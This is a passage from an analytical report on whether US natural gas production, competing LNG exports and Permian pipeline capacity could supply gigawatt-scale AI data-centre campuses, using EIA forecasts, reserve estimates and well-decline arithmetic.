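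With this curve, 40 rigs working only for the campus would take about two years and roughly 1,800 wells to reach 15 Bcf/d. By the end of the second year, the earliest wells would have lost over 60% of their initial output. If drilling stopped then, supply would drop by a third within a year, close to the IEA's figure for shale as a whole. The table shows what it would take to keep supply level.

| Stage | New wells | Rigs |
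|---|---:|---:|
| Building up to 15 Bcf/d, years 1 and 2 together | 1,800 | 40 |
| Holding it, year 3 | 500 | 23 |
| Holding it, year 5 | 400 | 18 |
| Holding it, year 7 | 350 | 16 |
| Holding it, long-run average per year | 270 | 12 |

The total is about 3,900 wells in the first seven years. Appalachian operators completed 834 wells in the year to September 2025 and kept output roughly level at about 37 Bcf/d. At the same ratio, keeping output level at 15 Bcf/d would take about 340 wells a year, which agrees well with the estimate for year 7.

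Aschenbrenner estimated that 40 rigs could drill his 1,200 wells in ten months, assuming three wells per rig a month. The Appalachian average is a little under two, so drilling them would take 16 months. He also made no allowance for production declining during construction. His largest error is in the number of new wells needed to maintain the supply, which a footnote puts at two a month, the work of a single rig. But 12 Bcf/d is about 365 Bcf a month, so at 20 Bcf per well, maintaining it would take 18 new wells a month, or six rigs at his assumed drilling speed.

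These corrections change his numbers more than his conclusion, because the drilling required is still well within the industry's experience. Adding 40 rigs for two years to the 36 already there would bring the region roughly back to the 80 that the essay says the Marcellus had in 2019. At present costs, a trillion-dollar campus would draw 24 GW and need only about a quarter as much gas. Supplying it would take about 440 wells and ten rigs for two years, then five rigs to maintain the supply.

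A new Haynesville well adds about as much gas as an Appalachian one, but a Haynesville rig drills only about 11 wells a year because the rock is deeper. Existing Haynesville wells also lose output faster, at about 4% a month compared with under 3% in Appalachia. In the Permian, most wells target oil, and no one would drill them for the gas alone. A new well there adds only about 2 MMcf/d, so adding 15 Bcf/d would take over 7,000 wells, before allowing for decline.

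A rig drills a well and another crew later fractures and completes it, so producers build up an inventory of drilled but uncompleted wells. Using up that inventory lets them sustain output with fewer rigs for a time. EIA counted 727 such wells in Appalachia in the third quarter of 2025. By November 2026 the number had fallen below 500 for the first time since 2022, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (2026). Drilling that many new wells would take roughly ten rigs a year. Once the inventory is gone, the region will need more rigs to keep its output steady.

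Range Resources, a producer in Pennsylvania, plans to raise production by 20% by the end of 2027 with only two rigs (Blum 2025, *AI’s endless thirst for power is driving a natural gas boom*). That is roughly 6–8% a year, depending on the starting date, which is faster than national growth in any recent decade. But two average Appalachian rigs drill about 45 wells a year, and at that rate the 1,800 wells for a 100 GW campus would take 40 years. The plan shows that Range's wells are very productive, but we can infer little from it about growth on the scale of the claim, because a 20% increase at one company is a small volume of gas.

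### How much gas is left

Estimates of the remaining gas differ by a factor of nearly eight, mainly because they count different things. Proved reserves, the narrowest measure, are the gas that companies can recover with reasonable certainty at current prices and using current methods. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) puts them at 583.9 Tcf. Marketed production in 2025 was about 43 Tcf, so reserves would last 13 or 14 years at that rate and less than seven if output doubled. EIA's breakdown by state places 103 Tcf of the total in Alaska, which has no gas pipeline to the rest of the country. Without Alaska, the reserves would last about 11 years at the 2025 rate.

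Producers keep adding to reserves as they drill and appraise their fields, so these figures don't mean that gas will run out in the 2030s. The estimates also depend on gas prices. Reserves stood at 691.0 Tcf at the end of 2022, according to Rigzone's *EIA Reveals Latest USA Oil, Gas Proved Reserves Figures*. They fell by about 15% over the next two years, even though production rose, because lower gas prices made some known gas unprofitable to extract.

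The widest measure adds gas that geologists expect but companies have yet to prove. The Potential Gas Committee's *Potential Supply of Natural Gas in the United States* (2025) estimates this unproved gas at 3,870 Tcf, with 39% in the committee's Atlantic area and 19% on the Gulf Coast. The committee's total future supply of 4,562 Tcf also includes 691 Tcf of proved reserves, which it dates to the end of 2023, although that is EIA's figure for 2022. With the latest reserves, the total is about 4,450 Tcf, which would last about a century at the 2025 production rate, or about 50 years at double that rate.

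Despite its precision, the committee's figure warrants caution. It covers technically recoverable gas, whatever the cost, and includes a "speculative" category for areas where no one has yet found any. The estimate rose by 507 Tcf in two years, which Colorado School of Mines' *Potential Gas Committee reports 15 percent increase to future natural gas supplies* (2025) attributes to very deep shale on the Gulf Coast, a new assessment of Alaska, and offshore areas the committee had not counted before. Little of that gas could reach a campus soon. The committee's members are volunteers from the gas industry and related fields, and producers, pipeline companies and trade associations help fund the agency that supports it.

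The US Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency, also estimates that resources are large. In 2026 it estimated that the Bossier Formation on the Gulf Coast holds 343.5 Tcf of undiscovered, technically recoverable gas, more than ten years of US consumption. Companies have so far produced 3.8 Tcf from the formation, and some of the shale is 18,000 feet down. The agency's estimate for the neighbouring Haynesville Formation is much smaller, at 47.9 Tcf, and USGS (2025) notes that the formation has already produced slightly more than that. For two deep shales in the Permian, the agency estimates 28.3 Tcf, or ten months of national consumption, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *USGS notes ‘significant’ undiscovered resources in Woodford, Barnett shales in Permian basin* (2026). These volumes overlap with the committee's and can't be added to them.

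One 100 GW campus would burn about 5.4 Tcf a year, or 162 Tcf over 30 years. That is less than 4% of the widest estimate, but nearly as much as the present proved reserves of Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio combined. Keeping national output at double its present level for 30 years would use about 2,600 Tcf, well over half of all the gas the committee expects to exist. The country has enough gas for the campuses on any of these measures except proved reserves alone, and proved reserves will grow if buyers sign long contracts at a good price.

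Geologists and investors disagree more about the quality of the remaining gas resources than about their size. Producers tend to drill their best land first, so later wells might yield less. Boswell, Pool and Carney (2025), in *Marcellus assessment shows continued expansion*, found no sign of such a decline in the Marcellus, where well productivity has held up and the productive area has expanded. (Carney works for a gas producer; the other two work for a federal laboratory and a state geological survey.) Citrini Research, which writes for investors, argues that the country has already used much of its cheapest supply. Both could be right if the Marcellus is an exception, or if the remaining gas is plentiful but more expensive.

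### How far the record can guide the next decade

Projecting past growth as a percentage gives a larger increase than projecting it as a volume. Production rose by 37 Bcf/d, or 56%, in the decade to 2023. Another 56% from the 2025 level would add 60 Bcf/d. Even 37 Bcf/d is at least twice what three campuses built at present costs would burn with any of the common generator types. It would also supply two, but not three, of the 100 GW campuses in the 2024 claim if they used combined-cycle plants. Both comparisons assume that data centres would get all of the new gas.

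Doubling production is harder than the growth rates alone suggest, because losses from old wells grow along with production. New wells now add about 40 Bcf/d a year. To double production in seven years, they would have to add about 48 Bcf/d in the first year, a fifth more than now, and about 87 Bcf/d in the seventh, more than twice the present rate. These figures assume that existing wells still lose 30% of their output each year. The real requirement would be higher, because rapid growth would leave the industry with younger wells, which decline faster.

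Gas production could grow faster than it has in the past, because producers have often had more gas than buyers wanted. Output was flat in 2024, when the benchmark price at Henry Hub in Louisiana averaged $2.19 per million Btu, the lowest since 2020. It rose again in 2025 after prices recovered. Early in 2024, by contrast, Berman (2024) argued in *Draining America First* that shale gas was at the beginning of the end. Record output in 2025 shows that the 2024 pause was not the start of a decline, though it doesn't settle what will happen in the 2030s. A campus owner willing to pay more than $2.19 could well draw out gas that producers did not supply in 2024.

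Some causes of the earlier growth can't recur on the same scale. Appalachian output has already risen from under 2 Bcf/d to 33, and the industry has largely finished moving from vertical to horizontal wells. Laterals can still get longer, but very few short ones remain to replace. Permian gas output will keep growing as long as oil drilling does, but a fall in the oil price could slow it even if data centres need more gas. Another decade of growth like 2009–2019 would therefore probably require a new source, such as the deep Gulf Coast shales, or new pipelines that allow Appalachian output to expand again.

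## Forecasts of gas supply and of the demands competing for it

US gas production and exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) are both growing faster than forecasters expected a year ago. Factories and ordinary power plants will also compete for some of the new supply. Data centres will get what is left unless they outbid the other buyers.

### EIA's forecast to 2027

EIA publishes two outlooks with different purposes. The *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts the current year and the next. EIA updates it every month using recent prices, storage levels and production data, along with assumptions about the weather, the oil market and new export plants. Each edition excludes events after a cutoff date. The October 2026 edition, published on 6 October, used information up to 1 October.

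The table comes from the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Its figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry gas production (Bcf/d) | 103.1 | 107.6 | 113.0 | 117.6 |
| Domestic consumption (Bcf/d) | 90.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| LNG exports (Bcf/d) | 11.9 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Henry Hub price ($ per million Btu) | 2.19 | 3.53 | 3.37 | 2.88 |

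EIA expects gas production to grow by 10 Bcf/d over two years, or 4.5% a year, the same rate as in the decade to 2023. It expects the price to fall because production is growing faster than domestic demand and exports combined.

The production forecast for 2027 has risen by 5.3 Bcf/d since March, when it was 112.3 (DiSavino, *US natgas output to hit record high in 2026, while demand declines*, 2026). It was 113.6 in June (Reuters, *US natgas output and demand to hit record highs in 2026*, 2026) and 116 in August (Reuters, *US natural gas output, demand to hit record highs in 2026*, 2026). Eastmoney gives 116.1 for October, and the forecast rose to 117.6 a month later. The total increase since March is more gas than a campus costing a trillion dollars at present costs would burn if it were powered by piston engines.

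Price forecasts, by contrast, fell. In January EIA expected Henry Hub to average just under $4.60 in 2027. Its forecast was $4.40 in February, according to EnergyNow (2026). EIA's May *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) lowered it from $3.59 to $3.18, and by November it was $2.88.

### Projections to 2050

For the *Annual Energy Outlook*, which runs to 2050, EIA fixes a set of laws, costs and resource estimates and calculates what would follow from them. It uses the National Energy Modeling System, a computer model with modules for each fuel, for power plants and for each group of consumers. The model repeatedly exchanges results with a model of the whole economy until the results converge. Its gas module sizes new interstate pipelines for January and August, the months of peak demand, according to EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The module adds an LNG plant when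 exports would be profitable over 20 years, according to EIA's *AEO2026 Fact Sheet*.

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) has 11 cases, and EIA says that none is a prediction. It renamed its central "Reference case" the "Counterfactual Baseline" because readers kept treating it as the most likely outcome. In all but two cases, dry gas production rises from 107 Bcf/d in 2025 to between 133 and 151 Bcf/d in 2050. The exceptions are the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes that each shale well eventually yields 50% more and that drilling technology improves 50% faster, and the Low case, which assumes the opposite.

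EIA's narrative gives production figures for 2050 but only charts earlier years. The figures below for 2030, 2035 and 2040 are therefore interpolated at a constant growth rate. They are only a rough guide to EIA's own paths, which are less even, partly because LNG plants add capacity in large steps.

| Dry gas production (Bcf/d) | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 (EIA) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High Oil and Gas Supply | 118 | 130 | 143 | 174 |
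| Most cases, upper end | 115 | 123 | 132 | 151 |
| Most cases, lower end | 112 | 117 | 122 | 133 |
| Low Oil and Gas Supply | 101 | 96 | 91 | 82 |

Production doesn't double by 2050 in any case, but no case includes demand on the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind, which weakens this as evidence against his claim. EIA assumes that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until at least 2040. In its High Electricity Demand case, growth continues at that pace until 2050, when data-centre servers across the country use 818 terawatt-hours a year, less than a single 100 GW cluster would. The baseline figure for 2050 is about 445 terawatt-hours, an average draw of 51 GW. In EIA's model, producers supply only as much gas as buyers want at the going price, so these cases can't show how much the industry could produce for a much larger customer.

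The baseline keeps a 2024 federal rule on carbon emissions from power plants, as Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* points out. Under that rule, new gas turbines without carbon capture may average no more than 40% of capacity over a year, which would suit a data centre badly. Two of the side cases drop the rule. EIA also assumed that Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, would stay below $70 a barrel until 2030, causing US oil output to fall. By October 2026, with war in the Gulf, its short-term forecast put Brent at an average of $96 for the year. If oil stays expensive, oil wells will produce more gas than the annual outlook projects.

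### How far earlier forecasts missed

In November 2025, EIA (2025) forecast a Henry Hub price of $4.00 for 2026 and LNG exports of 16 Bcf/d. Fuels Market News (2025) attributed the higher price to growing exports "amid flat production growth". A year later, EIA puts exports at 17.6 Bcf/d and the price at only $3.37. Exports can exceed the forecast while the price falls short of it because production is on course to rise by 5%.

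In February, after a severe winter storm had pushed prices up, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey correctly predicted that higher prices would lead to more drilling, more output and then lower prices. But EIA still expected a price of $4.40 for 2027, so it greatly underestimated the response.

Its long-term projections have changed even more. Stockman's *Pay Baby Pay* compares the last two annual outlooks. The 2025 edition projected that power plants would burn 34% less gas in 2050 than in 2025, whereas the 2026 edition projects that they will burn 31% more. Between the two editions, Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power, and EIA changed how its model groups the hours of the year, which made solar power look less economical. The 2025 edition implied that domestic gas demand would fall by 1% between 2025 and 2030, according to the American Gas Association's *Natural Gas Market Indicators*.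 EIA's short-term forecast now shows consumption rising by almost 3% by 2027.

The production forecast for next year can change by 5 Bcf/d in eight months, so a forecast for 2035 could easily be wrong by as much gas as several campuses would need. One year of forecasts that were too low doesn't prove a lasting bias.

### How much gas data centres will want

Published estimates of the extra gas that data centres will need start at about 3 Bcf/d. The largest estimate, which covers the whole power sector, is 17 Bcf/d. Stockman collected several of these estimates for Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, and found few that included a gas volume.

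Analysts at S&P Global, which sells data to the energy industry, estimated that data centres would add 3 to 6 Bcf/d of gas demand by 2030. They used a simplified model and presented the result as an opportunity for pipeline companies. In November 2025, BloombergNEF, which sells research on the energy transition, made a more detailed estimate that data-centre gas use would rise from 1.8 Bcf/d in 2025 to 6.8 Bcf/d in 2035, with much of the growth before 2030. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy with many oil and gas clients, expects the whole power sector to need an extra 17 Bcf/d by 2035, mainly because of data centres.

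Citrini (2025), in *Power Struggle*, assumed that about 100 GW of new gas plants would run around the clock. It chose that figure because it is roughly the capacity that turbine makers could deliver to the United States in the medium term. The note recommends gas companies' shares to investors, so Citrini gains if readers expect gas to become scarce.

The table converts each estimate at 0.15 to 0.2 Bcf/d per gigawatt, the range from combined-cycle plants to piston engines. It converts Citrini's estimate from gigawatts into gas.

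| Source | What it covers | By | Extra gas (Bcf/d) | Equivalent (GW) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S&P Global | Data centres | 2030 | 3–6 | 15–40 |
| BloombergNEF | Data centres | 2035 | 5 | 25–33 |
| Wood Mackenzie | All power plants | 2035 | 17 | 85–113 |
| Citrini | New gas plants | about 2035 | 15–20 | 100 |
| EIA, most cases | All power plants | 2050 | 3–15 | 15–101 |

Much of the spread comes from what each estimate counts. The two largest include gas burned for homes, factories and electric cars, while the two smallest cover data centres alone. The estimates also depend on the assumed source of electricity. Gas generates about 40% of US power, so an analyst who assumes a data centre draws on the average grid mix will count less than half as much gas as one who assumes it has its own gas plant. Using the average can understate gas use, because grid operators often meet additional demand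 with gas. The American Gas Association, the trade body of the gas utilities, found the same problem in forecasts of total US gas demand in 2030, where the power sector accounted for nearly 80% of the gap between EIA's 2025 outlook and a projection by the consultancy Rystad Energy.

The forecasts also differ on timing. BloombergNEF expects rapid growth before 2030, while in EIA's 2026 outlook, gas use by power plants levels off and declines until the early 2030s, then starts to rise.

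Political decisions can also change demand quickly. On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre projects in the state. EIA then cut its forecast for 2027 growth in Texas electricity demand from 14% to 6%, according to BIC Magazine's *EIA expects highest natural gas inventories*. West Texas is one of the two places where Aschenbrenner suggested building.

Three trillion-dollar campuses at present costs would burn 11 to 14 Bcf/d at full power, at least twice the growth that BloombergNEF expects from all US data centres combined. They would use most of Wood Mackenzie's figure. Three 100 GW campuses would exceed all of the estimates. The gas could still be available, because the analysts were estimating what companies are likely to build, not the most that producers could supply.

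### The rival claim of LNG

LNG exporters are ahead of data centres in the competition for new US gas. Large-scale US exports began only in 2016, and in the first half of 2026 they were 23% higher than a year earlier, according to EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026). EIA forecasts that exports will take 3.9 of the 10 Bcf/d of production added between 2025 and 2027. EIA's *Domestic and international demand drive natural gas production growth* (2026) explains that exports take most of the longer-run production growth in the annual outlook.

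Forecasts of LNG exports are firmer than those for data centres, because an export plant takes years to build and its owners commit the money at the start. Citing the International Energy Agency, Stockman reports that companies made final investment decisions on a record 8.8 Bcf/d of US export capacity in 2025 and on another 3 Bcf/d in the first half of 2026. Including plants already starting up at the beginning of 2026, about 20 Bcf/d of new capacity should be running by 2031, which would bring the national total to about 31 Bcf/d. EIA's annual outlook forecasts 27.7 Bcf/d by 2030. Liquefaction also burns gas, equal on average to 14% of the volume exported, so 15 Bcf/d of additional exports would require about 17 Bcf/d of production.

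The 2026 war in the Gulf has made exports more valuable. Fighting between the United States and Iran began on 28 February and soon disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, EIA estimated the lost LNG supply at over 10 Bcf/d, a fifth of the world total. Most of the loss was in Qatar, where an attack on 18 March damaged 17% of export capacity. The European benchmark price rose from an average of $11.27 per million Btu in February to $28.51 in October, nearly ten times the price at Henry Hub.

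American gas has stayed cheap because export plants were already running close to capacity, so foreign buyers can't take much more until new plants open. If prices abroad are still near present levels then, those buyers could outbid almost any other user. But prices abroad may well fall by then, as Qatar repairs its plants and new American ones start up.

Contracts don't guarantee that LNG plants will run at full capacity. In EIA's Low Oil and Gas Supply case, American gas becomes too expensive for foreign buyers, and exporters use only 40–50% of their capacity after 2030. EIA expects that capacity to be 27.7 Bcf/d by then, so 14 to 17 Bcf/d would go unused, about what a 100 GW campus would burn. So a campus willing to pay more than foreign buyers could get gas even if national production were lower than expected.

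### The Haynesville as supplier to the coast

Much of the new gas for export will come from the Haynesville, which is much closer to the Gulf Coast terminals than Appalachia is. Several Japanese companies, including Mitsubishi, JERA and Tokyo Gas, have bought producers or other assets in the field to secure their own supplies.

Output there responds to the price of gas. The field's production grew by 7% in the first half of 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *United States on Track for Record Natural Gas Production in 2026* (2026). In August, EIA forecast that its production would grow more than any other region's in 2027, as Industrial Info Resources' *Maintenance Curbs Feed Gas Demand for LNG, U.S. Says* reports. Rystad Energy projects much larger growth later, with production more than doubling by the early 2030s and peaking at over 37 Bcf/d. That would add over 21 Bcf/d, more than the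 total increase in LNG exports that Rystad expects over roughly the same period.

The western part of the field is expensive to drill because wells there are at least 17,000 feet deep and the rock is very hot and under high pressure. Rystad's analysts say a well there can be twice as productive as a typical older Haynesville well but costs three times as much to drill and complete. Each unit of gas would therefore cost about 50% more, though analysts expect companies to learn to drill these wells somewhat more cheaply.

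Neither of Aschenbrenner's suggested sites would burn Haynesville gas, but the field would still affect what campuses pay for gas. If exporters can't get enough from the Haynesville, they will bid for gas from West Texas and Appalachia, as far as the pipelines allow.

### The national balance

EIA forecasts that producers will add 10 Bcf/d between 2025 and 2027, with 3.9 going to LNG exports and 2.5 to domestic users, including any new data centres that EIA has counted. The other 3.5 Bcf/d would run 18 to 24 GW of generators, enough for about one trillion-dollar campus at present costs, but some of that gas will go into storage or by pipeline to Mexico and Canada.

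A balance for 2035 needs more assumptions. If LNG exports reach 30 Bcf/d, close to the capacity now running or under construction, they would take 17 Bcf/d more gas than in 2025, including the fuel that liquefaction plants burn. Pipeline exports and industry might take another 3 Bcf/d, which is only a rough guess. If homes and offices use no more than now, the rest would be available for electricity.

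| Growth in production, 2025–2035 | Extra supply (Bcf/d) | Left for power (Bcf/d) | Equivalent (GW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citrini's estimate at forward prices | 15–20 | none | none |
| Same volume as in 2013–2023 | 37 | 17 | 85–113 |
| Pace forecast for 2025–2027, kept up for a decade | 50 | 30 | 150–200 |
| Doubling | 108 | 88 | 440–590 |

If output grows by 37 Bcf/d, the added gas would be enough for three campuses at present costs, or for one 100 GW campus with combined-cycle plants, with little left for any other new power plant. Rystad projects similar growth of 37.5 Bcf/d by 2038.

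In the 50 Bcf/d case, production would grow about 46% in ten years, almost exactly as much as it did between 2015 and 2025. This growth would supply three campuses at present costs and still leave 16 to 19 Bcf/d for other power plants, about as much as Wood Mackenzie expects the whole sector to need. It could instead run two 100 GW campuses with the most efficient plants, but not three.

Three 100 GW campuses would need 45 to 60 Bcf/d of gas. Exports and industry would need another 20 Bcf/d, so production would have to grow by 60–74% in the decade. The most it has grown in a decade since the shale boom began is 64%. The 2024 version of the claim would therefore require growth close to or above that record, with nearly all the new gas for electricity going to the three campuses.

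Less gas would be left for data centres by 2031, the date in the claim. Growth of 5 Bcf/d a year would add 30 Bcf/d from 2025, but most of the new LNG plants should be open by then. After subtracting 17 Bcf/d for those plants and about 2 Bcf/d for industry and pipeline exports, 11 Bcf/d would remain. With combined-cycle plants, that could just run three trillion-dollar campuses built at present costs, but it could not run one 100 GW campus.

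These sums assume that power plants get only the gas that other users leave, but in practice price decides who gets it. If the price rises, some utilities will burn more coal, some factories will use less gas, and developers will cancel some planned LNG plants. More wind and solar power would also free gas that existing power plants now burn.

### Whether new gas will cost more

Citrini made the pessimistic case in October 2025. It expected LNG and power generation to add about 35 Bcf/d of demand over the next decade, while producers would add only 15 to 20 Bcf/d of supply at futures prices, which were around $3.20 per million Btu for the early 2030s. It expected growth in gas from the Permian's oil wells to slow to 1.5–2 Bcf/d a year, leaving the rest of the growth to fields drilled mainly for gas. Three large producers, EQT, Aethon and Comstock, had said they needed $5 before they would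 expand much.

Stockman reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political position, using Rystad's estimates of break-even prices, the lowest prices at which production is profitable. Gas with a break-even price above $4 per thousand cubic feet (about $4 per million Btu) made up 4% of US production in 2025 and would make up nearly 20% by the late 2030s. This expensive gas affects the market price more than the average cost does, because buyers need all of the gas and the price has to be high enough to keep the highest-cost producers drilling. Stockman therefore expects Henry Hub prices in the late 2030s to be double their 2020–2025 average.

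Stockman also stresses that output of gas costing less than $2 to produce will decline steeply from 2026, but this is weaker evidence of scarcity. The cheapest gas comes mostly from wells that companies have already drilled and paid for, so its break-even price covers only running costs. Output from those wells would shrink quickly in any year, and the new wells replacing them would look more expensive because their break-even prices include drilling costs.

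So far, gas has been more plentiful than the pessimists expected. EIA forecasts 10 Bcf/d of growth in the first two years alone, half to two-thirds of what Citrini allowed for a decade. It forecasts an average price of about $3.10 over those years, slightly below the futures price that Citrini considered too low. BloombergNEF, which also expected tight supply, calculated that LNG and data centres would need 19 Bcf/d of new gas between 2025 and 2030, or 3.8 Bcf/d a year, but producers are adding about 5. BloombergNEF expected demand to exceed supply every year until 2030, whereas EIA now expects average gas storage to be about 3% higher in 2027 than in 2026.

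Some of this may be luck. Few forecasters had anticipated a war that would raise oil prices and so encourage drilling that also produces gas. EIA now expects US oil output in 2026 to be 0.3 million barrels a day higher than it forecast in November 2025. At the Permian's ratio of about 4,200 cubic feet of gas per barrel, the extra oil would come with 1.3 Bcf/d of gas, roughly a quarter of the year's growth in gas production. Warm weather also helped lower the latest price forecast.

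Gas supply has also yet to face its hardest test, since most of the LNG plants under construction will open after 2027. Stockman's argument mainly concerns the 2030s. EIA's annual outlook also puts Henry Hub at $5 to $6 in the early 2030s in most of its cases, although it predates most of this year's price cuts. Futures prices do little to settle the question because hardly anyone trades gas that far ahead. In late June 2026, Stockman found an estimated 210,000 contracts settled for August delivery, seven for January 2030 and none for any month after February 2031.

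Low prices could cause the next shortage. In February, EIA expected gas prices above $4 in 2027, which would make drilling in the Haynesville quite profitable. At $2.88, companies there have less reason to drill, and output from their existing wells declines quickly.

The dispute is about price, and neither side says the gas can't be produced. Citrini expects drillers to increase output if prices rise, and Rystad, which projects 35% growth by 2038, already assumes buyers will pay for the expensive Haynesville wells. A campus owner who signed a long-term contract at $5 would be paying the price that EQT, Aethon and Comstock have asked for.

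## Regional data: West Texas

In West Texas, some companies spent much of early 2026 paying others to take their gas. The Permian Basin is mainly an oil field, and most of its gas is associated gas, which comes up with the oil whether or not a pipeline has room for it. Fortune (2026) explains that the basin has an extensive network of crude oil pipelines but fewer for gas, so local surpluses build up.

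The Permian's marketed production was 27.6 Bcf/d in 2025, almost a quarter of the US total. Wood Mackenzie put output at about 24 Bcf/d in June 2026, presumably counting gas after liquids are removed, and expects more than 29 Bcf/d by 2030. Generators burn processed gas, so the 24 Bcf/d figure is better for comparison with a campus's needs.

A producer without pipeline space can pay someone to take the gas, flare it (burn it at the well), or shut the well and lose the oil too. Paying is often worthwhile. In March 2026 the price at Waha averaged a record low of about −$3.70 per million Btu, according to Global LNG Hub's *Waha gas prices hit record negative levels amid permian takeaway constraints* (2026). At that price, an oil producer paid about $16 to get rid of the 4,200 cubic feet of gas that comes with each barrel of oil, which it could easily afford this year.

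### Negative prices at Waha

Waha prices were negative on 172 days in 2024 and 105 days in 2025, according to World Pipelines (2026). They were negative on 118 of the first 131 days of 2026, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Permian gas-pipeline debottlenecking advancing at full speed*. They did not recover until 16 June, which would bring the 2026 total to about 150 days. The lowest price Fortune reported was −$9.75, in March.

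Such prices were rarer a decade ago, partly because environmental rules were looser and many drillers could flare unwanted gas, as BOE Report notes. Some still do. In March, Fortune reported that flaring events were at a five-year high, though a count of events doesn't measure how much gas was burned. Even if producers flared 1% of the basin's output, that gas would fuel less than 2 GW of combined-cycle plants. Permian Resources and Devon Energy were among the producers that shut in wells instead of flaring, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Commodity Price*.

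The surplus behind these prices was small compared with what a trillion-dollar campus would need. In June the pipeline company Kinder Morgan expanded its Gulf Coast Express line by about 0.57 Bcf/d. The Waha price rose from −$1.03 on 8 June to above zero by 16 June, according to Wood Mackenzie. Hot weather also helped (Swanson, 2026, *New US pipeline brings relief to Permian gas prices*). The added capacity could supply about 4 GW of combined-cycle plants, whereas a trillion-dollar campus at present costs would draw 24 GW. The true surplus was larger because it included gas that producers had shut in or flared, but a campus of that size would probably have used it up long before reaching full power.

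The Waha price is also a spot price, for next-day delivery. Producers with firm pipeline contracts can sell their gas in other markets, so a price of −$5 at Waha doesn't mean all Permian gas sells for −$5. The price is good evidence of a pipeline bottleneck but poor evidence of what a campus would pay under a 20-year contract, or of how much gas producers could add for it.

### Pipelines due by 2030

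Developers are building quickly to relieve the bottleneck. SynMax's *The Permian Production Potential From Hugh Brinson & Blackcomb Pipelines* counts 5.27 Bcf/d of new capacity between mid-2026 and early 2027 and calls it the largest such expansion in the basin's history. Swanson puts the total due by 2030 at about 11.5 Bcf/d, but that article predates the final decision on Permian Link, the last line in the table.

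| Pipeline | Capacity (Bcf/d) | Start | Destination |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Gulf Coast Express expansion | 0.57 | Opened June 2026 | South Texas |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 1 | 1.5 | Due October 2026 | Dallas–Fort Worth area |
| Blackcomb | 2.5 | Due October 2026 | South Texas |
| Hugh Brinson, phase 2 | 0.7 | Early 2027 | Dallas–Fort Worth area |
| Saguaro Connector | 2.8 | 2027–28 | Mexican border |
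| Eiger Express | 3.7 | 2028 | Houston area |
| Desert Southwest | 2.3 | 2029 | Arizona |
| Permian Link | 2.8 | Third quarter of 2030 | Central US pipeline system |

Saguaro is the least certain of these because it would feed a planned LNG plant in Mexico. Its date comes from a 2024 EIA estimate.

When every pipeline is full, the local price has no floor because additional gas can't be shipped out. Once a pipeline has spare room, traders buy gas at Waha and sell it on the coast until the price gap roughly equals the cost of moving it. Companies pay for reserved space whether or not they use it, so the extra cost of shipping is little more than the fuel for the compressors. The local discount should therefore shrink to well under a dollar as long as some of the new capacity is unused.

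How long that will last depends on oil companies. The Matterhorn pipeline opened in late 2024 and eased the bottleneck in 2025, but by early 2026 production had outgrown the pipelines again. The next wave of pipelines is much larger. Wood Mackenzie expects output to grow by about 5 Bcf/d by 2030, less than half of the new pipeline capacity due by then. But the new lines also make drilling more attractive, and RBN Energy (2026) suggests that production could rise sharply.

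A campus built in West Texas for its free gas would probably lose that advantage before it reached full size. Each $1 rise in the price per million Btu would add about $1.4 billion a year to the fuel bill of a 24 GW campus running combined-cycle plants at full power, which is small compared with the campus's $1 trillion cost. The large amount of gas already flowing nearby is a more lasting advantage.

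A data-centre company can also have the gas piped elsewhere, as with Permian Link. The 434-mile pipeline will cost about $4.2 billion and supply new power plants for an unnamed hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies) under long-term contracts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Gas Withdrawals Hit Record as Pipeline for Hyperscaler Targets 2030* (2026). Its 2.8 Bcf/d could fuel about 19 GW of combined-cycle plants, almost enough for a trillion-dollar campus, though other customers may take some of the gas. The planned capacity grew by a third within months, from the 2.1 Bcf/d Kinder Morgan was offering in mid-2026 (RBN Energy, 2026).

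### The share a campus would take

The table compares Wood Mackenzie's figures for Permian output with the fuel that two campuses would need at full power. One is a trillion-dollar campus at present costs, with 20 GW of computers, and the other is the 100 GW campus in the 2024 claim.

| Campus and generators | Gas (Bcf/d) | Share of output now | Share of 2030 forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 GW of computers, combined cycle | 3.6 | 15% | 12% |
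| 20 GW of computers, engines | 4.8 | 20% | 17% |
| 20 GW of computers, simple cycle | 5.6 | 23% | 19% |
| 100 GW total, combined cycle | 14.8 | 62% | 51% |
| 100 GW total, engines | 19.9 | 83% | 69% |
| 100 GW total, simple cycle | 23.2 | 97% | 80% |

The growth that Wood Mackenzie expects by 2030 could supply one campus at present costs if the campus used combined-cycle plants or engines and got nearly all of the new gas. With the same generators, three such campuses would take 37–49% of the basin's 2030 output, so they would have to outbid the buyers in Mexico, on the Gulf Coast and elsewhere who now receive Permian gas.

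A 100 GW campus in West Texas looks implausible by 2031. Even with the most efficient plants, it would take half the gas produced in the country's second-largest producing region, and much of that gas will be under contract to LNG plants and utilities by then. If producers filled all 11.5 Bcf/d of new pipeline capacity by the early 2030s, the region's output would exceed 35 Bcf/d, but the campus would still need about 40% of it.

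### Dependence on oil

In October, EIA forecast a 2026 Brent price of $96 a barrel, well above the 2025 average of $69. Such a rise would normally lead to more drilling and therefore more gas, but for several months Permian gas had no way out of the basin. In March, DiSavino's *US natgas prices at Waha Hub in Texas remain negative* reported that some analysts expected gas output to fall in the short term and grow later. In late May, after 78 trading days of negative prices, Reuters' *US natgas prices at Waha remain negative but rise to 16-week high* (2026) reported that some companies had reduced gas output.

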